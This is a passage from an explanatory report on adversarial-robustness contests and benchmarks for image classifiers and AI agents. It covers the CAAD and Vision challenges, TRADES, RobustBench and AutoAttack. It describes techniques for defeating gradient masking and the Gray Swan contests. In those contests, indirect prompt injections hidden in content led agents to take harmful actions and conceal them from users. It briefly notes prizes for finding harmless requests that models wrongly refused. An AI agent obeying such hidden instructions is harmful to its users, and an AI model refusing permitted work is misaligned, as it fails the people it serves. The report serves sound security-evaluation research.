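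Athalye and Carlini answer that a serious attacker would expect that there might be a defence and try to get around it. Even a black-box attacker, as they use the term, may know the type of defence and lack only its exact settings. They add that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

Later black-box tests give each side some support. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built a stronger black-box attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* and tested it on the top three defences from 2017. It fooled the winner on 20% of images, the second-placed entry on 70% and the third-placed on 64%. The winner held up fairly well against an attack its makers hadn't seen. Several of these researchers had also built the second-placed defence, and their new attack used the same kind of image transformation,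 so the 70% result is closer to that of an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

Sharma and colleagues' black-box attack fooled the 2017 winner on all 1,000 practice images. Their test was harsher than the original contest, because CAAD allowed changes of up to 32 and they had built the attack using two of the four classifiers inside the defence. But one attack in the 2017 final had already fooled the same defence on 88% of images, under the contest's own limits and without any access to the defence. The reply that the method was robust to black-box attacks is therefore true of most such attacks but not all, and an attacker needs only one that works.

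The contest also required entrants to publish their code, so the defence was unlikely to stay secret. Sponsors would usually want this rule because publication helps research. But the prize should then go to a defence that still works after publication. Organisers could test for this by giving attackers the finalists' code and a few months to try to break the defences before paying the prize.

### What lasted from 2017

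The winning attack has stayed useful for longer than the winning defence. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method TSAIL used to win both attack tracks. The method succeeded in 78.2% of non-targeted cases, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' best baseline, and in 40.2% of targeted cases, compared with 20.0%. The targeted result depended heavily on guessing correctly which classifiers the defenders would use. According to Sharma and colleagues, the attack worked mainly on publicly available classifiers that many defenders had reused, and hardly at all on unfamiliar ones.

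Xie and colleagues used the non-targeted attack as the baseline for their own, which beat it by 6.6 points on average. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) still lists it first among methods for making attacks transfer from one model to another. Attacks may stay useful longer than defences because a successful attack proves that a model can be fooled, while a successful defence shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A sponsor that wants lasting results may do well to pay for good attacks, which later researchers can use to test defences.

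The published code also saved work for teams in the 2018 CAAD contest, who could start from the best 2017 programs. Attacks had improved considerably within a year. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2017 winning attack, adjusted for a tighter time limit, reached only seventh place in a practice round.

### The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018

One of the 2017 organisers joined researchers from Tübingen and elsewhere to run a different contest in 2018. In their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that the 2017 rules had made defence too easy because attackers had to make generic images instead of tailoring them to one model. In the new contest, an attack could send a model up to 1,000 trial images for each photograph, but it received only the model's final answer, without its confidence or any access to its internal workings. The contest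 was still black-box, but it was harder for defenders and left less room for gradient masking, in which a defence hides the internal signals many attacks use but leaves the model just as easy to fool.

The contest set no fixed limit on changes. The organisers instead measured how large a change an attack needed to fool the model, as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. They scored each defence against the five best attacks:

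Score = median, over all images, of the smallest change with which any of the five attacks fooled the model

Each image was scored by the smallest change that fooled the model, or as zero if the model got the unaltered image wrong. Only the most effective attack on each image mattered, so a defence couldn't make up for failing against one attack by resisting four weaker ones. Because the overall score was the median across images, a model could be very easy to fool on almost half of them and still win. For example, if the smallest successful changes on five images are 0, 1, 4, 5 and 9, the score is 4, and it would still be 4 if the second figure fell from 1 to 0.

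The organisers planned to replace the five attacks with the current best ones every two weeks, to keep defences from adapting to a fixed set (AIcrowd, *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*). Their account of the results, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), reports that they did so in only two development rounds before the final.

Running 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images, with 1,000 trials each, could take 925 days of processor time. The organisers cut this to at most 82 days by testing all the entries on a few images and dropping the weaker half at each stage. Amazon donated $65,000 of computing for the evaluation. The prizes totalled $15,000 in computing credits, with $250 for each of the top 20 teams in each track. A sponsor that wants a demanding test should expect to spend more on testing than on prizes.

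The contest drew over 3,000 submissions, and under the contest's rules the winning defences were much harder to fool than the baselines. Brendel and colleagues then tested the winners against white-box attacks, which the 2017 organisers had not done, and found that the improvement carried over only "to a small extent".

The winning defences also used different methods from those of 2017. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-placed targeted attack, reports that most of the winning models used forms of adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. Denoisers were "notably absent". The new rules may have caused this change, or research published between the two contests, including Athalye and Carlini's, may have done so. By late 2018 Sharma and colleagues regarded adversarial training as the only defence that had held up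 over time.

### TRADES

The winning team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Petuum, used a form of adversarial training called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain that a model can fail on an altered image for two reasons. It may get the original image wrong too, or it may get the original right but only narrowly, so that a small change tips it into a wrong answer. Standard adversarial training trains the model to give the right answer on altered images, which mixes the two problems. TRADES treats them separately, by making the following sum as small as possible:

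Training loss = error on the original image + (1/λ) × largest change in the model's output that a permitted alteration can cause

The second term penalises a model for changing its prediction when an image changes slightly, whether or not the original prediction was right. A larger value of 1/λ gives this term more weight. Zhang and colleagues tested different weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under white-box attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 81.7%. A contest that scored only altered images would push teams towards high values of 1/λ, even if users would prefer a model that makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images.

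In the 2018 final, attacks needed changes 11.4% larger on average to fool the TRADES entry than to fool the runner-up. This figure is a mean, but the official ranking used the median.

With a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack, compared with 47.0% for the best-known earlier form of adversarial training. When Zhang and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20, accuracy fell only to 56.4%. The attack that had won in 2017 left accuracy at 58.0%, so it was a slightly easier test than the standard white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own defence, which is the kind of evidence the 2017 contest was meant to improve on, but they published their code and trained models for others to attack.

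TRADES became a standard form of adversarial training and a common baseline for later defences. Stronger standard attack suites have since lowered its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only a few percentage points.

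## Contests that pay people to break AI systems

The defence that won the 2017 contest failed completely once attackers could see inside it. In September 2018 Google Brain, which had run that contest, announced another with much stricter rules, the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives its goal as "zero confident classification errors". The contest would pay both attackers and defenders. More recent contests, run by the security company Gray Swan, pay only attackers.

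### Ninety days without a mistake

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set the rules for a contest in which defenders built programs to tell birds from bicycles, with the option to abstain. Attackers could submit any image. They broke a defence by finding a single image that people agreed was a bird and the program called a bicycle, or the reverse. Because a program that always abstained would never make this mistake, each defence also had to label at least 80% of a secret set of ordinary images without error.

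Most of the rules address a fault in earlier contests:

| Rule | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| One confident mistake breaks a defence | Average scores hid complete failures against single attacks |
| Attackers get the defence's code and trained model | Some defences worked only while attackers couldn't see them |
| Attackers may submit any image | Real attackers needn't keep to small changes in pixels |
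| At least three people judge each image and must all agree | With no limit on changes, an altered image may no longer show what the original did |
| A defence must survive for 90 days, while organisers publish new attacks every week | Contests ended on a fixed date, before attackers could adapt |
| Attackers share half of the prize pool | Attackers gained little by concentrating on the strongest defences |

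The other half of the pool would go to the first defence to survive 90 days after being "staked", meaning that a small prize was offered for breaking it. A review board would stake the most promising defences. A team could also stake its own defence by putting up the prize money, which it would get back if nobody broke the defence. A team that doubted its work would be unlikely to do this, so the option would have given organisers some information about quality, though it also favoured teams with money.

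Defenders also had a reason to attack one another. Defences that were staked at the same time and survived would split the main prize, so breaking a rival's defence could be worth more to a defender than the small attack prize.

Like DARPA's desert races, the 90-day rule is a coarse measure of progress, because a defence that lasted 89 days would win no more than one that lasted an hour. Brown and colleagues considered smaller prizes for shorter periods, which would have given a finer measure.

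### The warm-up, and the contest that followed

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted proof that someone could defend against three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted the images, and the other two made small changes to pixels. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a stored copy of the project page, lists the results as percentages. Each model could abstain on a fifth of the images.

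| Entry | Date | Ordinary images | Rotations and shifts | First pixel attack | Second pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Zhang and Li | January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95 |
| Google baseline, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Google baseline, trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8 |

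Zhang and Li's entry used a version of TRADES, the method that won the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. The second pixel attack used only 100 images, so the 5-point gap between the top two entries on that attack reflects a difference of only a few images.

A perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues had written a few lines of code that used random noise and gradient masking to stop both pixel attacks completely, without solving the underlying problem. Qin and Uesato's entry was a more serious attempt, since its name indicates adversarial training, but Uesato had helped invent the first pixel attack. The main contest would have tested the entry against attackers who were free to try something new.

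There is no record that the main contest ever opened. In April 2020 the organisers wrote on the project page that they were verifying the December entry and preparing to launch. The project's code was last changed on September 17, 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, last updated in December 2025, still lists that date. Neither record mentions a staked defence or any payment.

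The organisers gave no reason on the project page, but running the contest under its rules would have been expensive. If 30 teams had each submitted the daily maximum of ten images, the contest would have needed 900 human judgements a day, or 81,000 over 90 days. The review board had also promised to examine every submitted image before awarding the main prize. Brown and colleagues had not set the size of the prize pool, and they didn't expect they could afford to stake every defence.

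The standard may also have been out of reach. Thirty teams would send 27,000 images in 90 days, and a defence that mislabelled only one in 10,000 would have about a 7% chance of labelling them all correctly. A contest that nobody wins costs little in prizes, but this one had no end date, so the organisers could have been paying judges for years.

### Paying only the attackers

Gray Swan's contests are simpler to run because the organizers don't have to recruit defenders. Participants attack models that companies have already built, an exercise known as red-teaming. Most targets are AI agents, systems that use a language model to take actions such as sending email or editing code. Many attacks are indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

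Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was the main sponsor and ruled on appeals (Gray Swan, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers added to the prize money. The contest is probably the closest any government has come to the vulnerability-finding competitions that Whittlestone and Clark proposed, although they had vision systems in mind.

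Participants tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office, without knowing which model they were attacking. An automated judge scored each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts. They could win prizes for their total number of successes, for speed, and for being first to break a particular model in a particular setting. They could also win prizes for finding harmless requests that a model refused, since a model that refuses everything is useless.

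Attackers broke every model in every setting. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 1.47% against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Seven of the 22 models remain anonymous at their developers' request, so the public can't use the ranking to compare all of them. A government that pays for such a contest could make disclosure a condition of taking part.

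*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a second contest, which ran for three weeks in late 2025. An attack now usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to its user. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 settings that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

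Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times. In October 2026 it relaunched its platform with its largest competition so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the sponsors were Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and Gray Swan planned to release new settings each week until November 2. The rules required a person to operate each AI agent being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026) explains that the targets were agents as companies deploy them, which makes the results more relevant to users than tests in simplified settings.

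### What a success rate measures

The success rates in these contests depend on the attackers as well as the models. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating them as measures of security in real use, because participants could choose which models and settings to attack and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

They also call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were within a single exchange, because attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The bound holds for the information attackers had, but not for their skill or persistence. A more skilled attacker could have succeeded more often, and a real attacker can try the same target hundreds of times.

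Comparisons between models are more reliable. In the late 2025 contest, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. The ranking also didn't simply follow general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Across all 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack success rates was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. A prize for low attack success rates would therefore be less likely to reward general capability than a prize for accuracy on ImageNetV2, though 13 models are a small sample.

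The success rate is more informative than the number of successes. In late 2025, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model, so a sponsor that attracted twice as many attempts could expect about twice as many successes even if the models stayed the same.

Many of the successes were also near-copies of one another. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but one participant had supplied a group of 63 almost identical attacks that worked in 21 settings and against nine models. The top five participants in the earlier contest each had exactly 924 successes. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they may have reached a ceiling by breaking nearly every combination of model and setting, perhaps often by reusing the same idea. Paying for each success encourages such reuse. A sponsor that wants to find as many different weaknesses as possible should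 pay much more for the first use of an idea than for the twentieth.

### Measuring effort

Measuring how much work a success takes is an alternative to counting successes. The simplest version is:

Cost per success = attackers' total costs / number of successes

Nobody recorded the attackers' total costs in the two 2025 contests, but the prize money is a rough substitute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the number of participants in the first contest.

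| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |
| Prize money per attempt | 9.5 cents | 14.7 cents |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

Prize money per success rose by two thirds, mostly because the sponsors paid more for each attempt. Attempts per success hardly changed, so the increase doesn't show that the models had become harder to break. Even the number of attempts isn't comparable, because the late 2025 contest had the harder goal of keeping the attack hidden.

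Prize money is also much lower than the cost of the attacks. Only 161 people won anything in spring 2025. Others took part for practice, reputation or enjoyment, and the top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews. If each attempt took one minute, participants spent 30,000 hours, which at $20 an hour would be worth $600,000, or almost $10 per successful attack.

Time to first success is easy to understand. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, attackers broke some models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled attackers could usually break them within about a day. These are his recollections, not published measurements, but they give a buyer a better idea of the risk than a success rate of 2% does.

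Organisers should count the total hours attackers work rather than the time elapsed, since a hundred people working at once will usually find a weakness sooner than one person. If organisers report the median, they can also include systems that nobody breaks. Suppose attackers break a model in three settings after 2, 5 and 40 hours, and give up on two others after 100 hours each. The median is 40 hours, however long the last two would have taken.

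Success after a fixed number of attempts is the version that developers publish most often. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then:

Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This formula can be badly wrong in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. Some settings were evidently much harder to break than others, so extra attempts achieved little in them. Organisers should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

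They should also agree on which numbers to use. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* found that Anthropic had reported results from campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI had mostly reported results from single attempts.

Any measure of effort depends on who is attacking. Fredrikson says attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If the best attackers left, the cost per success would rise and the models would look more robust. A sponsor could correct for this by including the same older model in every round. If that model also became harder to break, the attackers had probably become weaker. The same check would suit the red-teaming phases in the Senate bill.

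### Did the results make later models more robust?

Gray Swan gave the co-sponsors of the spring 2025 contest the full set of attacks so that they could test their next models. After the second contest, it gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on openly available ones. The UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, received all the attacks. CAISI will use the data to improve its own security measurements, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

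Gray Swan also turned 4,700 of the spring attacks into a benchmark. At first, most models failed in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attempts. Anthropic then included the benchmark in the safety reports it publishes with new models, and by mid-2026 its models had nearly reached the best possible score. According to TechFeed, Anthropic therefore replaced it with a benchmark that uses 1,130 attacks in 28 settings, which it had developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate on the new benchmark after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5.

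This is good evidence that a developer used the contests to measure its progress, but weaker evidence that the contests caused the progress. Gray Swan built the first benchmark from attacks that Anthropic had also received, so a high score could partly reflect training on those attacks. Training on more attacks can also make agents easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026).

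New attacks by people are a better test than existing ones, because developers can't have trained on them. In Gray Swan's contests, the lowest attack success rate against any model fell from 1.47% in spring 2025 to 0.5% in late 2025, in both cases for an Anthropic model. The two contests had different goals and participants, so the drop is evidence, but not proof, that the models improved.

Dziemian and colleagues compared two generations of Google's model more directly by running 2,679 successful attacks from the late 2025 contest against both. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because participants had designed some of the attacks to break it. But even if all of those attacks, at most 369, worked again, about 36% of the others must have worked too. Gemini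 3 Pro was therefore much more robust, at least to these attacks. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, at about the time of the contest, so the contest's data can hardly explain the improvement. Data from the spring contest, which Google DeepMind had co-sponsored, might have contributed.

Developers are also starting to automate the attackers' work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes existing red-teaming methods as a bottleneck because they don't scale, and says the company's latest models have already reached the limit of commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained a model to find weaknesses that the company could fix before release. Cost per success is easier to define for an automated attacker, since a sponsor can run the same program with the same computing budget against each new model. The program will become outdated as developers learn to resist it, so a sponsor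 would still need people to look for attacks it misses.

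## RobustBench, a public ranking with no prize

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, runs the same automatic attacks on every entry. Gray Swan's contests depend instead on skilled people, so their results can change just because different people took part. Researchers at Tübingen, Princeton and the Swiss university EPFL launched RobustBench in 2020. It has no closing date and no prize, though a high rank helps researchers claim in a paper that their method is the best yet. Its scores on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, cover methods from 2018 to 2024 and are the nearest thing to a long record of research aimed at one robustness number.

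### Defences that only hid the signal

The winner of the 2017 contest failed completely once attackers could see inside it, which was not unusual. Most white-box attacks use the model's gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each number in an image would increase the model's error. The attack moves each number a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any number that has passed the allowed limit, and repeats this many times.

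Gradient masking stops this process without making the model more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the model classifies the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even though images that fool the model still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had claimed white-box robustness, and seven relied on gradient masking. Six of the seven failed completely under new attacks and the other failed partly. The new attacks got around three kinds of masking:

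- Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs this step as normal but calculates the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which is nearly true.
- Some defences alter the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences process the image over and over before classifying it, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the calculation avoids the repeated steps.

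The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Inventors responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They had picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that an inventor's own adaptive test is weak evidence of robustness.

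The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. However, no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, and the researchers conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) automated as much of the testing as they could. Their suite, AutoAttack, combines three white-box attacks with a black-box random search. An image counts against the model if any of the four attacks succeeds. The tester has no settings to choose, which removes a common reason attacks are too weak.

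One of the attacks deals with a kind of masking that can arise by accident. A classifier gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If two classes score 10 and 8, the model is 88% confident in the first. If a network multiplies every score by 20, its answers stay the same, but its confidence becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the usual gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore have the attack reduce a ratio instead:

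Margin = (score of the correct class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The model is wrong once the margin falls below zero. Multiplying all the scores by 20 leaves the margin unchanged, so the attack still has a direction to follow. One defended model had 89.5% accuracy under the attack that used the ordinary gradient and 0% under the one that used the margin.

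Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involved no randomness. It gave 48 of them a lower score than their inventors had reported, and the exception differed by only 0.03 points. Thirteen models lost more than 10 points, including eight that lost more than 30. One fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. Early forms of adversarial training, including TRADES, typically lost about 3 points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

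### Rules for a ranking that can be wrong

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a permanent ranking. For the main CIFAR-10 list, the attacker knows everything about the model and may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Entrants must publish a paper and give the trained model to the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves.

RobustBench also excludes three types of defence that AutoAttack can't test reliably: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. This could exclude a good defence, and Croce and colleagues accept that it may bias the ranking. They preferred to score fewer defences reliably than to include them all with inflated scores, and promised to relax the rules if better tests appeared.

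Because AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses, anyone may submit a stronger attack. The list ranks models by their lowest accuracy under any known attack and also shows their AutoAttack score. AutoAttack raises a warning if its black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. This is a sign of gradient masking, because an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't.

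The warning came from experience with a defence designed to destroy gradients. Its inventors reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and repeating the black-box attack from more starting points reduced it to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another version of the defence to 0.16%.

Three later entries each added a component to a model that was already on the list. RobustBench gives these accuracies under attack, in percent:

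| Added component | Original model | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block (2021) | 66.6 | 71.3 | 64.2 |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 73.7 | 75.3 | 73.1 |

Every addition improved on its original model when tested with AutoAttack alone, but scored below that model under stronger attacks. The original models may have undiscovered weaknesses too, so the additions didn't necessarily do harm, but there is no longer evidence that they helped. AutoAttack gave a warning in the first case but not in the other two. The attack that lowered the MeanSparse scores used the technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 for steps with no useful gradient.

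The neural ODE entry would have won a prize for the highest AutoAttack score at the end of 2021 by almost five points. The maintainers of a ranking can correct such a mistake by changing a number, but a sponsor can't easily recover prize money, which is another reason to delay payment while others attack the winner. Corrections also spread slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses AutoAttack scores and still lists the second MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.3%.

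### From 44% to 74%

An ordinary classifier on the RobustBench list is 94.8% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% accurate under attack. The main advances since adversarial training are listed below. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

| Date | Accuracy under attack (%) | Network | Added training images | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
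| 2018 | 44.0 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 53.1 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | TRADES |
| 2019 | 59.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled images | More data |
| October 2020 | 65.9 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra images | Larger network |
| March 2021 | 66.6 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra images | New ways of altering training images |
| 2023 | 70.7 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | Better synthetic images |
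| 2023 | 71.1 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | Network design |
| 2024 | 73.7 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | More data and a larger network |

Progress has slowed. The top score rose by about 22 points between 2018 and October 2020 and by 8 points from then until 2024. The 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026.

New training methods account for perhaps a third to a half of the 30-point rise. TRADES added 9 points with the same network and no new data. By 2022, newer methods had raised that network to 58.0%, a total gain of 14 points, still without added images. But the current leader trains with TRADES rather than a newer method, so most of the 21 points gained since 2019 came from something other than new training methods.

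Data was the largest part. The entries that used a WideResNet-70-16 show its effect at a fixed network size:

| Training data | Date | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 57.1 |
| Plus 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 64.2 |
| Plus extra images | 2020 | 65.9 |
| Plus 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 66.1 |
| Plus 50 million better synthetic images | 2023 | 70.7 |

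The two 2020 results come from the same paper, so the 8.7-point difference between them is the cleanest estimate of how much the extra images helped. Image quality seems to have mattered more than quantity, since the 2023 entry scored 4.6 points higher than the 2021 entry with half as many synthetic images.

Larger networks helped mainly when they had more data. In the same 2020 paper, moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a 70-16 added 3.1 points with extra images, while moving from a 34-20 to a 70-16 without them added only 0.3. These shares are approximate because the gains depend on one another and the papers differ in smaller details.

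Similarly, on ImageNet's natural shifts, more varied data improved robustness more than specialised techniques did. A sponsor that rewarded this score without limiting data or computing would favour teams that could afford to generate hundreds of millions of images. Separate rankings that held the network and data fixed would make the effect of new methods easier to see.

### The remaining gap to people

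The current record belongs to researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic data, the simplest is:

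Error measure under attack = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of training images. A, B, a, b and E are constants that the researchers estimate. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that accuracy would level off near 90% as the network and dataset grow.

The formulas implied that the previous record holder's network was too large for its computing budget. With the same budget, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger one.

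To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000, that had fooled their best model, and classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If people would also classify the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy is 90.5%, about 17 points above the model's. This estimate is rough. It comes from three people who knew the project, and the attack had altered the images to fool the model rather than people.

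The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and that some clearly showed a different one. Without those images, the model scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%, so the gap stays about the same. A prize for reaching 95% on the original test would probably be impossible to win, and a sponsor could find this out cheaply by having people take the test first.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly a billion times as many as their record model needed. That would take 25,000 high-end processors 3,000 years. Closing the gap therefore depends on better methods, which is a reason to fund new ideas instead of more computing power.

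### Are tiny pixel changes the right problem?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues object to the whole approach. They looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped run the 2017 contest.

Real attackers have easier options. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who stream a boxing match illegally get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers accept the worse picture. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original image to stay close to.

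A limit on each pixel value is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but can change many pixel values by far more than 8. For the 727 spoiled images, by contrast, the limit was loose enough to allow changes to what the picture showed. Gilmer and colleagues found it worrying that the field relied so heavily on this one metric when later work had so often overturned the reported scores.

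Models that do well on this test also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a stop sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so they make about 13 times as many errors. Part of this gap comes from older network designs, but across the whole list, defended models still average 7.6 percentage points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

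Croce and colleagues concede that a high score doesn't make a model safe to use. They consider resistance to small changes necessary, since an attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, but not sufficient. They also found that models with higher accuracy under attack did better on corrupted and newly collected images, but those models were often more accurate in general, which could explain much of the link. Protection against other kinds of attack looks poor. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, worst-case accuracy was below random guessing in a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. That result depends on how extreme the strongest attacks were.

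Robustness is also worth studying for reasons unrelated to security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that even when a classifier is more accurate than people, an attacker's changes can often lower its accuracy to that of random guessing, far below what any person would score. This suggests that the classifier recognises objects differently from people. If so, robustness is a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy.

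The best defence of the toy problem is that its precision exposes false progress, which makes RobustBench a good model for checking research claims. Everyone agreed on what an attacker could change and what counted as a mistake, so Croce and Hein could show that 48 of 49 scores were too high. They could not have done this if each inventor had chosen a more realistic but vaguer goal. Gilmer and colleagues are still right that the scores are weak evidence of how secure real products are, so RobustBench is a weak basis for deciding which system to buy.

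### The same problem with language models

Language models lack even this agreed starting point. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problems studied in attacking and defending these models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem, which remains unsolved after a decade.

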